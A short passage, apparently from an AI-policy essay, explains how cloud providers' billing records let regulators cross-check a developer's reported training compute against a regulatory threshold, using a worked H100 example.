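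Cloud providers' records also make direct rules on developers easier to enforce. Suppose a developer tells a regulator that its new model took 8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, just below a threshold of 10²⁵. Its cloud provider's bills show that it had 10,000 H100s for 90 days, enough for about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer may have used the difference for failed experiments or for serving users, so the bills alone don't prove that it misreported. But they show the regulator which three months to ask about, and the developer knows that the provider has its own records.
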